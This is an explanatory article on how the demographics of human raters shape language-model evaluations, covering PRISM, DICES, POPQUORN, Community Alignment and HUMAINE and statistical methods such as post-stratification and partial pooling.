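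1. They drew a panel at random. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole national sample, and others had 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.
2. They averaged the panel's ratings of each model and picked the model with the highest average.
3. They calculated how the whole national sample had rated that model, and did the same for three parts of it: people who were not men, people who were not white and people under 45.
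4. They repeated the draw many times to see how often each kind of panel picked a good or a bad model for each population.

Smaller panels more often picked a model that the population rated poorly. Panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that were worse for people outside that group. In the US, panels of 100 men made choices that were worse for the whole population than those of representative panels of the same size.

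More surprisingly, the panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the whole population than representative panels of the same size. But non-white participants were worse off under the white panels' choices.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 70% of the population is white and people rate two models as follows:

| | White people | Non-white people | Everyone |
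| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | 70 | 56 | 65.8 |
| Model Y | 65 | 66 | 65.3 |

A white panel sees X ahead by five points and will usually pick it. A representative panel sees a gap of only half a point, which random variation easily hides, so it picks Y almost as often as X. The white panel therefore finds the model with the higher overall average more reliably. But picking X instead of Y raises that average by half a point while non-white people lose ten points, and an evaluator who tracked only the average would record an improvement.

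Kirk and colleagues did not test whether this mechanism was behind their result, and they caution that the differences could be artefacts of small samples. The results were similar when they repeated the analysis using how often people chose a model, which does not require everyone to use the slider in the same way, and the UK results were also similar. But the analysis cannot show whether a group lost out because it had different tastes or because it asked different questions.

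The researchers also looked for the model that Americans chose most often. When the best one appeared with three random other models, participants gave it the highest score 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone in a population.

A model with a 45% share in a four-way choice can still win most of its head-to-head comparisons, because it beats all three rivals when it comes first and may beat two of them when it does not. If it came second every time it failed to win, its average head-to-head win rate would be 82%. If it came last every time it failed to win, the rate would be 45%, as with a divisive model that many people love and most dislike. The rate would be 71% under the natural extension of the Bradley–Terry model to four options, assuming three equally strong rivals.

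The best model for the US could therefore beat every other model head to head, yet raters could still prefer another model in more than half of the four-way comparisons. Those raters may differ from one comparison to the next.

### The same people in 2025

The 21 models date from 2023 or earlier and newer ones have replaced them, so PRISM's rankings no longer help in choosing a model. The range of answers was also narrow because developers had already trained most of the models to behave in certain ways, and participants therefore could not show a preference for anything else. The later Community Alignment project found the candidate answers too alike.

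The *PRISM-X* study tested whether the preferences had lasted. In September 2025, 92% of its 530 participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%.

The researchers also tested how much it helps to adapt a model to individual people's preferences. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on all participants' pooled PRISM ratings and another to adapt to each participant's own ratings. Participants then compared four models without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, they chose the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, and the original 22.0%. They chose a fourth model, which received a written description of the participant, 17.7% of the time,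 largely because its answers were shorter.

The individually adapted model would beat the pooled one in about 53% of head-to-head comparisons, a lead of borderline statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared. This weakens the case that a diverse pool must produce a model that suits nobody, although Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may have adapted to people indirectly, through the subjects they raised. The experiment tested individual tailoring, not whether regions rank models differently.

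Participants' shared preferences partly reflected a liking for long and agreeable answers. Each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, and participants gave higher ratings to flattery and to models that behaved like a friend. If most groups reward these traits, models' win rates may look similar across groups even where the groups disagree about what an answer should say.

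## DICES: many raters judging the same conversations

PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so a group could rank the models differently just because it asked about different things. Researchers can rule this out by giving everyone the same items. If younger and older people judge the same 350 conversations and the younger ones object to more of them, the difference comes from the raters.

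This design also lets researchers split each judgement into three parts: how objectionable people generally find the conversation, how strict the rater usually is, and a remainder. The remainder combines the rater's particular reaction to that conversation with carelessness.

DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, is a public dataset built on this idea, mostly by researchers at Google. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). DICES has at least 60 raters for each of its 1,340 conversations.

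### The conversations, the raters and the questions

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke LaMDA, a Google chatbot, into giving an unsafe reply. Each is at most five turns long. DICES contains two sets of conversations, each with its own pool of raters.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, all in the US |
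| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Who rated what | Each rater judged some conversations | Every rater judged every conversation |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

Raters reported their gender, ethnicity and age group, and many also gave their education. For the smaller set, Aroyo and colleagues wanted ten people in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups. The 104 people they kept were 49 from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. By ethnicity, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. These numbers suit comparisons between groups, but the pool does not match the demographic makeup of the US population.

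Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about the chatbot's last reply. The questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if they answered "unsure" to any question and "yes" to none, and "safe" otherwise. In the smaller set, just over 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

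This rule makes small errors add up. Someone who wrongly answers "yes" 2% of the time, independently on each of 16 questions, will rate 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe. A group of slightly less careful raters could therefore look like a group with stricter standards.

DICES raters judged the safety of one reply at a time rather than choosing between two, so the dataset contains no win rates and cannot be used to rank models.

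In one conversation, the user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user came back. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters called it unsafe. With groups this small, the margin of error on the 34-point gap is about ±27 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, and even here raters within each group disagreed.

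### Which traits made a difference

Homan and colleagues analysed both sets together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 verdicts. They used multilevel models, which give each rater a level of strictness and each conversation a level of offensiveness. The models then estimate how much strictness varies with raters' recorded traits. The individual strictness levels account for correlation among each rater's verdicts.

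The table below shows the results from their simpler model, which treats each trait separately. Their paper labels the effects as odds ratios, but the model is a probit, so the table uses the probit curve to convert them to probabilities. The conversion assumes a conversation that a typical member of the comparison group has a 30% chance of calling unsafe.

| Group | Comparison group | Chance of "unsafe" | 95% interval |
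| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Asian | White | 73% | 60–83% |
| Indigenous | White | 62% | 38–82% |
| Latino | White | 39% | 26–54% |
| Black | White | 35% | 22–50% |
| East Asian | White | 12% | 6–21% |
| Women | Men | 38% | 29–48% |
| Generation X and older | Generation Z | 14% | 11–17% |

Some of these differences are large, but the model has no term for country. Many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, so their result may partly reflect where they lived and how they were hired. Only ten raters were Indigenous. The gender difference could be zero.

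The age interval is also about half as wide as one would expect with this many raters. The paper counts 254 age groups for 252 raters, so a few people apparently appear under two ages, which may have distorted the estimate. According to both the coefficients and the discussion, younger people called more conversations unsafe, but one passage states the reverse.

Raters with the same recorded traits still varied widely in how likely they were to call a conversation unsafe. If the typical member of such a group has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, the middle two thirds of the group range from about 8% to 65%. That spread is much wider than the gap between men and women.

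Homan and colleagues emphasise combinations of traits. White women called more conversations unsafe than White men did, whereas East Asian women called fewer unsafe than East Asian men did. The interval for this contrast barely excludes zero, and there were only 24 East Asian raters. Homan and colleagues also describe Indigenous raters without a college education as about three times as likely as White raters to report unsafe content, but the interval runs from 0.8 to 15.7, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

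The paper says that ethnicity had no clear effect until combined with other traits, but its simpler model shows clear differences for three ethnic groups. Adding the combinations barely improved the predictions, and the share of variation that the full model captured, including the personal levels, stayed at 60%. Combinations can reveal that a trait's effect differs between groups, but DICES does not show that they matter more than single traits.

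As with PRISM's harsh raters, a stricter group may still rank the models in the same order as everyone else. The order changes only if the groups react differently to particular replies, for instance if one group minds crude jokes and the other political remarks.

### Disagreement within groups

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, asked whether people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else. They used the 104 raters who judged all 350 conversations, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

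Agreement was low both within and between demographic groups. It was 0.19 among men and 0.18 between men and women. Among Black raters it was 0.19, and between Black raters and others it was 0.18. Within groups, agreement ranged from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that agreement was much higher on other measures, partly because this one adjusts for "safe" being the more common verdict. Still, sharing a gender or ethnicity does little to predict whether two raters will agree.

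The researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the scores to see which results could be due to chance. Neither age nor gender alone stood out from chance. Several combinations of ethnicity and gender did, but only two DICES results remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The nine White men agreed with each other 26% more than with other raters, largely because they chose "safe" over "unsafe" nearly three to one. Latina women agreed with raters outside their group more than chance would predict, which doesn't suggest a separate point of view.

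There are similar doubts about POPQUORN, a University of Michigan dataset that initially seemed to show strong demographic effects. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 responses from 1,484 people on Prolific, a sample that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black participants rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White participants did, and people aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

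However, their analysis adjusted for the comment but not for the person, so it treated 50 ratings by one person as if they came from 50 people. They reported a highly significant difference between Black and Asian participants, but a correlation of only about 0.07 between one person's ratings would be enough to make it non-significant.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the offensiveness ratings and gave each person a separate baseline. No single demographic trait then had a clear effect, either in these ratings or in a second dataset on hate speech. Their method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may miss real ones. Some traits still mattered in combination with the content. In POPQUORN, the number of hateful words in a comment raised older people's scores more than younger people's. Unlike a general tendency to be strict, this kind of difference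 could change a comparison between two replies.

Maurer and colleagues also split the raters of a third dataset into two random halves with similar demographics, and only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. In a fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. This is partly because both questions are almost the same as asking whether the comment is toxic.

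In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B to predict how a particular person would rate a text. They used five datasets, including DICES-350 and two parts of POPQUORN, whose two creators were on the team. Some versions of the model received the rater's age, gender, race and education, some received an identification number, some received both, and some received neither.

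The traits improved predictions a little for raters whose other ratings were in the training data, and the identification number helped much more. For raters who were not in the training data, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The earlier gain came mostly from raters whose combination of traits was unique, so the traits effectively identified the individual. These results come from one model trained on a limited number of raters (104 in DICES), and it could have missed a weak but real pattern.

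The wider literature mostly agrees. A 2023 analysis of eight datasets by Deng and colleagues found that traits such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters (as cited in Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025, *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*).

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google and two universities, comes closer to pairwise preference because people chose between two courses of action. A pool of 550 people, mostly from the US and the UK, judged 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. One dilemma was whether to book a trip in a five-minute flash sale before checking one's savings and work schedule. Women and men each favoured the impulsive option 42% of the time, and the four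 age groups ranged from 41% to 43%.

Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the choices as consistent across groups, though people aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. They give no significance test for this difference. Averages over many dilemmas can also hide differences that cancel out. If young people chose empathy more often in family disputes and older people did so in workplace disputes, both groups could have the same average while disagreeing about most of the dilemmas.

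### How a trait can explain 1% and still matter

Groups can differ clearly even when group membership only weakly predicts how an individual will vote. For example, two equally large groups might compare models A and B, with group 1 voting for A 45% of the time and group 2 voting for A 55% of the time. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B counts as 0.

1. Overall, A gets 50% of the votes, so the variance of a single vote is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
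2. Each group's average is 0.05 away from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025.
3. Group membership therefore explains 0.0025 / 0.25 = 1% of the variance. The other 99% lies within the groups.

Someone who knows a voter's group can guess the vote correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Two people from the same group agree 50.5% of the time and two people from different groups agree 49.5% of the time, so a study of agreement could easily miss the difference. Yet group 1 prefers B and group 2 prefers A, and their win rates are 70 Elo points apart.

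The same calculation for other gaps, again with equal groups and an overall split of 50–50, gives these figures:

| Win rates in the two groups | Variance explained | Votes guessed correctly | Elo difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47.5% and 52.5% | 0.25% | 52.5% | 35 |
| 45% and 55% | 1% | 55% | 70 |
| 40% and 60% | 4% | 60% | 141 |
| 30% and 70% | 16% | 70% | 294 |

The two kinds of figure diverge because individual quirks largely cancel out in an average over many people, while a tendency shared by the whole group does not. The evidence from Orlikowski and colleagues suggests that age and gender will be of little use to a developer who wants to predict one person's choices and tailor a model to them. But a trait that explains 1% of the variance can still reverse which model a population appears to prefer, because that result depends on group averages.

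This also helps explain why two analyses of DICES give different advice about age. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no unusual agreement within age groups and suggested that recruiting a range of ages may be less crucial. Homan and colleagues had more raters and found a clear age difference in average strictness. Evaluators measuring win rates should hesitate to disregard age based on agreement scores, especially since the HUMAINE study later found age differences in how people rank models.

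### Choosing which traits to record

The fact that a trait explains little variance is therefore a poor reason to leave it out. Age, sex, education and country are useful partly because official statistics give the population shares that post-stratification requires. An attitude such as tolerance of swearing may predict votes better, but nobody can reweight a rater pool by it without knowing how common it is in the population.

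The subject matter should guide which other rater characteristics a study records, such as ethnicity for the conversation about lynching or medical training for a test of medical answers. Expertise also mattered in DICES, where Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of those cases, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".

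Evaluators should also give each rater a stable anonymous identifier, so that analysts can account for repeated votes by the same person. Publishing individual votes with each rater's traits would let others study combinations of traits, although a rare combination may identify a rater. Homan and colleagues merged several small ethnic categories to reduce that risk.

Recording a trait is much cheaper than recruiting enough people to study it. Four ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders make 24 combinations, so 240 raters would average only ten per combination. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters and, if money is short, giving each of them fewer items. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest first having a very diverse pool judge all of a small set of items, then using the differences that appear to decide whom to recruit for the main study. The first stage would need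 far more than nine people in a group, or the main study may be balanced on a trait that seemed important only by chance.

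## Community Alignment: national samples and the answers they could choose from

DICES gave many people the same conversations but asked only whether a reply was safe. Researchers at Meta gave people in five countries the same everyday prompts and asked which of four answers they preferred. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared these choices with what 21 language models write by default. They suspected that raters often cannot express a preference because all the available answers lean the same way.

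### The survey

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country in age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched in race. YouGov usually draws on an opt-in panel, so the samples may still differ from their countries in other ways.

The researchers put together 60 everyday chatbot prompts, such as a request for dinner ideas or a summary of the fall of Rome. Each participant saw a random 20 in the local language. In India, half the participants read Hindi and half English. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote four short answers to each prompt. One was the model's ordinary reply, called the default answer. For the other three, the researchers asked the model for contrasting perspectives and usually kept one answer from each end of a value dimension and a balanced one.

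For 42 of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of people's beliefs:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values** (18 prompts). Traditional values emphasise religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
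- **Survival versus self-expression values** (24 prompts). Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust in outsiders. Self-expression values favour tolerance, environmental protection and a say in decisions.

For a prompt about how mitochondria became part of human cells, the traditional answer called them a sign of "the divine hand", and the secular-rational answer explained that early cells had engulfed bacteria. For a three-day trip to New York, the survival answer recommended famous landmarks and well-known restaurants to minimise risk, while the self-expression answer suggested underground music venues in Brooklyn.

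Zhang and colleagues gave a participant 1 point for choosing the secular-rational answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one, then averaged the points. They did the same for self-expression and survival.

### Differences within and between countries

In all five countries, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values. The spread looked similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for everyday prompts, the two dimensions capture differences within countries but not between them.

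That is surprising, because Inglehart and Welzel built the dimensions from questions that countries answer very differently, such as how important God is in a person's life. The researchers suspect that requests for travel tips and writing help do not bring out those differences. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from the World Values Survey that Brazilians and Italians will want different answers from a chatbot.

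The spread within countries is less certain than it looks, because each person's scores rest on very few choices. A random set of 20 prompts includes, on average, six about traditional values and eight about survival values. The main analysis also excludes choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time. If the default was about equally popular across prompts, the typical American's scores rest on two choices about traditional values and three about survival values.

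A population could look divided on these values even if its members were all alike. If nobody cared about the values and everyone picked at random among the three remaining answers, with two choices each, a third of people would score 0.25 or less and another third would score 0.75 or more. The researchers could have checked for this by scoring each person on two separate halves of their prompts and seeing whether the scores agreed, but the paper reports no such check. People surely differ in these values, but the survey does not show how strongly the differences affect which chatbot answers they choose.

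The choices that the main analysis leaves out show a large difference between countries.

| Country | Choices that went to the default answer |
| --- | --- |
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Picking at random among four answers would give 25%. The 26-point gap between the US and India is far too large to be sampling error, since 3,000 people in each country made 20 choices each. The gap also matters more for a win rate than the similar value scores do, because a developer would normally be testing the default answer.

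Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two answers of that kind to choose from. Their labels support this only for secular-rational values. They labeled most of the defaults on traditional topics as secular-rational, but only 4 of the 24 defaults on survival topics as self-expression.

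The default may have been popular simply because it was useful. When the prompt was a request for keyboard shortcuts, the default listed six, while the balanced and self-expression answers listed none. It is less clear why Indians and Brazilians chose the default less often. Their tastes may differ, or translation may have changed how the answers read.

### How the researchers arrived at 41%

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts freely. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular-rational, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced answer participants had seen. A model got 1 point for "more", 0 for "less" and 0.5 for the occasional tie, and its score was the average over the prompts.

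In English, nearly all the models scored as both secular-rational and self-expressive. Zhang and colleagues found that only 41% of participants, apparently counting just those in the US, reached the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% scored below every model on at least one.

This does not mean that people liked 41% of the models' answers, since Americans chose Llama's default answer 61% of the time. The 41% figure also depends on several features of the method.

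Each extra dimension adds another cut-off that people have to clear to count as aligned. If 65% of people cleared each cut-off, independently of the others, 42% would count as aligned with two dimensions and 27% with three. Zhang and colleagues say that their two dimensions do not cover all human values, and that they chose them to show that models miss even very broad differences.

Adding a model to the test can raise the 41% figure but cannot lower it. One unusually traditional and survival-oriented model could have raised it a great deal, even if the other 20 had stayed the same.

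**Number of choices per person**

If Americans had picked at random and both cut-offs were 0.5, about 42% would have counted as aligned. The paper shows the real cut-offs only on a graph, so this comparison is rough, but it means a figure near 41% could arise without any real disagreement among participants. The small number of choices also exaggerates how much more people vary than models. A model's score on traditional values averages 18 answers, while an American's averages about two. If both picked at random, people's scores would be three times as spread out as models'.

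The judge recorded which way an answer leaned but not how far. A person who wanted a moderate answer could choose the balanced one and score 0.5, but a model whose answers were always slightly more secular than the balanced one would score 1. On English answers that the researchers had labeled, the judge was right 80% of the time about traditional values and 89% about survival values. The researchers had picked those answers partly because they were clearly distinct, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers may be lower. Random mistakes would pull the models' scores towards the middle, so they cannot explain the models' strong lean, but a consistent bias in the judge could.

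Models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may lean differently.

The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people the models fail to serve. The evidence that the models' answers resemble one another is stronger, and it extends beyond these 60 prompts. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which Zhang and colleagues cite, used 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave very similar answers.

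### When the preferred answer is missing

The candidate set (the answers a rater can choose from) limits what a win rate can show. Suppose an evaluator tests how models reply to someone who is grieving. In the target population, 40% want a reply that draws on religious faith and 60% want a secular one. The rater pool matches the population perfectly.

Models A and B each give a secular reply. A's is warmer, and 70% of each group prefers it. The evaluator then adds model C, which gives a religious reply.

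| Comparison | A's win rate among people who want a religious reply | A's win rate among people who want a secular reply | Pooled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A against C | 10% | 90% | 58% |

When raters choose only between A and B, the groups seem to agree. A's worst-group win rate is 70%, so neither post-stratification nor better recruitment would change the winner. The disagreement appears only when C is added, and the mix of raters then matters.

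The result for A against B is still correct, and a company choosing between those two models can rely on it, but it does not show that both groups are happy with A's reply. An evaluator can get some warning of dissatisfaction by letting raters say that both answers are bad, as Arena does, and reporting those votes separately for each group instead of counting them as ties. Raters can also describe what is missing. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants could describe a better answer when none of the options suited them, and they also wrote their own answers to four prompts. The study helped the researchers decide which value dimensions to focus on.

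The researchers drew sets of four ordinary answers from each model to see how often a set lacked a certain kind of answer. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values in the answers more varied.

Most win rates come from pairs of answers, where such contrasts are even rarer. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, the 15% would imply a chance of about 4% per answer. About 8% of pairs would then offer a choice between a traditional answer and a non-traditional one. For survival values, the figure would be about 16%.

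The researchers got much more varied answers by asking one model to write four at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

For example, one prompt was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" All four of GPT-4o's ordinary answers began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind or what they were putting off. When the model had to write four diverse answers, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and another said that slowing down was valuable in itself.

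Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama models to favour particular values. In 31 of 32 tests judged by GPT-4o, the diverse sets worked better than either kind of ordinary set.

Diverse sets of answers work well for finding out what people want, but a test of a finished model still needs the model's ordinary answers, because those are what its users will see. An evaluator could have raters compare these with a fixed set of reference answers that express different values. If one group often preferred a reference answer, the evaluator would learn what the model was failing to offer that group.

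### The public dataset

Meta used the new method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which people chose among four answers. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. The 3,603 raters lived in the same five countries but came through a data-labeling platform instead of YouGov, and they worked in two rounds in 2025. They had to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

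Meta wanted the raters to match each country's generative AI users in age, gender and education, and used national figures for ethnicity. The recruiters missed these targets by a wide margin. People over 55 had trouble with the website and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. All raters needed some English to read the instructions, which may have made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the US.

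In the second round, the researchers sought people from groups that were missing from the first. They then selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. It is within five percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where it is within ten. They could not balance education, and about three quarters of the Americans in the subset have a degree. Zhang and colleagues warn that the subset is not fully representative. Even a subset that met every target would represent only people who already use AI, which excludes many older adults.

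At least ten people judged each of 2,582 items, so researchers can study disagreement about the same answers, which PRISM's design rarely allowed. With ten people, the margin of error on a single item is about ±31 percentage points, too wide to show how a population divides over it, but researchers can look for patterns across many items.

The shared prompts also avoid some of the subjects on which values clash most. Meta had a model write them and ruled out politics, health and human rights, among other topics. *PLURAL* (2026), a project that collects data on values in different countries, used Community Alignment for comparison but kept only the prompts that raters had written, because the shared ones might not bring out people's values.

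Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidate answers, so researchers can use the dataset to study which kinds of answer people prefer, but not to calculate win rates between models. Answers that differ in values may also be alike in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 9,432 pairs of answers from the English part of the dataset and found that both answers agreed with the user to the same degree in 68% of them. Those pairs cannot show whether people prefer a model that agrees with them, even if the raters represent the population well.

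## HUMAINE: a leaderboard weighted to the US and UK census

HUMAINE was built to find out which of several models people in the US and the UK prefer. Community Alignment's data cannot be used for this because a single model wrote all the answers. Prolific, the company that supplied PRISM's participants, had 23,404 people compare 28 models. It recruited them by age, ethnicity and politics, then reweighted the results to match the two countries' populations. The paper on the study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

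Prolific makes its money by selling access to people like these. Its *Validate your AI models with real-world testing* advertises more than 200,000 of them and over 300 filters for selecting them. Prolific also tells customers that it uses HUMAINE's method in all its custom evaluations. It therefore benefits commercially from a finding that results depend on who the raters are, but it has published the votes so outsiders can check the analysis. Other researchers have used the votes to choose sets of models for divided populations.

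### Recruitment and conversations

Prolific set recruitment targets for 22 groups, which it calls strata.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ | 18–34, 35–54, 55+ |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

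The strata overlap, so a 60-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. The launch article, Hugging Face's *HUMAINE* (2025), gives a target of about 1,000 people per stratum, and the finished study had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons in each. People could take part more than once, but the study collected about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per person, so repeat voting, a serious problem on Arena, hardly matters here.

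Participants picked a topic from their own work, hobbies or daily life and chatted with two unnamed models side by side. They had to send at least three messages, and the median conversation had six turns. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour. A small OpenAI model checked for one-word messages and pasted text, and Prolific removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

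Every message went to both models at once. This keeps the two conversations comparable but can make them less natural. If only one model asks a question, a reply that answers it may make no sense in the other conversation. Participants also watched the answers appear on screen, so a model could lose votes for being slow.

An algorithm based on TrueSkill, a rating system for games, chose which models to pair. It favoured pairs whose outcome was hard to predict, and it ran separately in each stratum. This gets more information out of each vote, but strong models mostly meet other strong models, which lowers their raw win rates. The ranking therefore uses a statistical model that adjusts for the strength of each opponent.

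### Five judgements per comparison

At the end, participants compared the two models on five things and could call a tie on each:

- task performance and reasoning
- communication style
- how smoothly the conversation flowed and adapted
- trust, ethics and safety
- the overall winner

The first four came from a pilot study in which 514 Americans rated models on 30 qualities, such as tone, accuracy and cultural awareness. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so Prolific's researchers merged the 30 qualities into four. They could not separate effectiveness from reasoning, for example.

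The five remaining judgements also overlap heavily. A single factor accounts for 65% of their variation, according to Prolific's June 2026 follow-up, *The State of HUMAINE*. Most people seem to form one general impression that influences their other judgements. In about 17% of the votes that named a winner, however, the person preferred the losing model on at least one of the four qualities, a trade-off that the overall win rate doesn't show.

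### How the statistical model works

The model extends Bradley–Terry in two ways. It allows for ties, and it lets an AI model's strength depend on who is voting.

Each AI model gets a baseline skill, θ, and a small bonus or penalty, u, for every demographic group. When someone compares A with B, their age, ethnicity and politics each contribute an adjustment. A's advantage, η, is the gap in baseline skill plus the gap in adjustments:

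η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Here u is the sum of the three adjustments. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on roughly the same scale as one. The advantage then gives the chance of each outcome:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. The tie parameter, ν, is larger for judgements where people often call a tie. When ν is 0.222, two equally good models tie 10% of the time.

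Suppose ν is 0.222 and A's baseline skill is 0.10 higher than B's. Then A wins 49.5% of comparisons, B wins 40.5%, and the rest are ties. Counting a tie as half a win, A averages 0.545 points per comparison. With ties excluded, A's lead is about 35 Elo points.

If people aged 55 and over have a penalty of 0.13 for A and a bonus of 0.13 for B, the gap is −0.26, or −0.15 after dividing by √3. A's advantage in this group falls from 0.10 to −0.05 and its expected points fall to 0.478, so A loses to B among older people despite being the overall favourite.

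The adjustments for one trait average to zero, so the other age groups must lean towards A. The table completes the example for one country and leaves out ethnicity and politics.

| Age group | Share of population | Scaled adjustment | A's advantage | A's expected points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 28% | +0.10 | 0.20 | 0.589 |
| 35–54 | 32% | +0.05 | 0.15 | 0.567 |
| 55+ | 40% | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.478 |

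### Partial pooling

A group's estimated adjustment may be large purely by chance. HUMAINE reduces this risk with partial pooling, which shrinks each group's adjustment towards zero, and shrinks it more when the group has supplied little data. The amount of shrinkage also depends on the trait. For example, if age groups differ consistently across many AI models but political groups hardly differ, the statistical model allows larger adjustments for age and shrinks all the political ones more.

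Suppose scaled adjustments for age are typically about 0.10 in size, and the older group's own votes imply an adjustment of −0.15. If that estimate comes from 100 direct comparisons of A and B, partial pooling keeps about 47% of it, by a standard approximation. The adjustment shrinks to −0.07, and A still appears to win among older people. With 1,000 comparisons, partial pooling keeps 90%, so the adjustment is −0.135 and B wins.

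Partial pooling prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide real disagreement in a small group. A minority that dislikes the favourite but has cast few votes will seem to agree with everyone else. This matters in HUMAINE because its 28 models make 378 possible pairs, and the whole study averaged only 63 comparisons per pair. Most of the evidence about how any one group compares two models is therefore indirect and comes from those models' results against others.

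### Post-stratification in practice

Prolific recruited similar numbers from large and small groups, so its pool did not match either country's population. To correct this, it weighted each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population. In the example, the weighted adjustment is 0.28 × 0.10 + 0.32 × 0.05 − 0.40 × 0.15 = −0.016. A's advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.084, and its expected points fall from 0.545 to 0.538.

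Because the adjustments add up, Prolific needs only the population share of each age, ethnic and political group, not of each combination, such as Asian Labour voters over 55. The paper describes all the weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must come from another source. The published formula also does not show how much each country counts towards the joint ranking.

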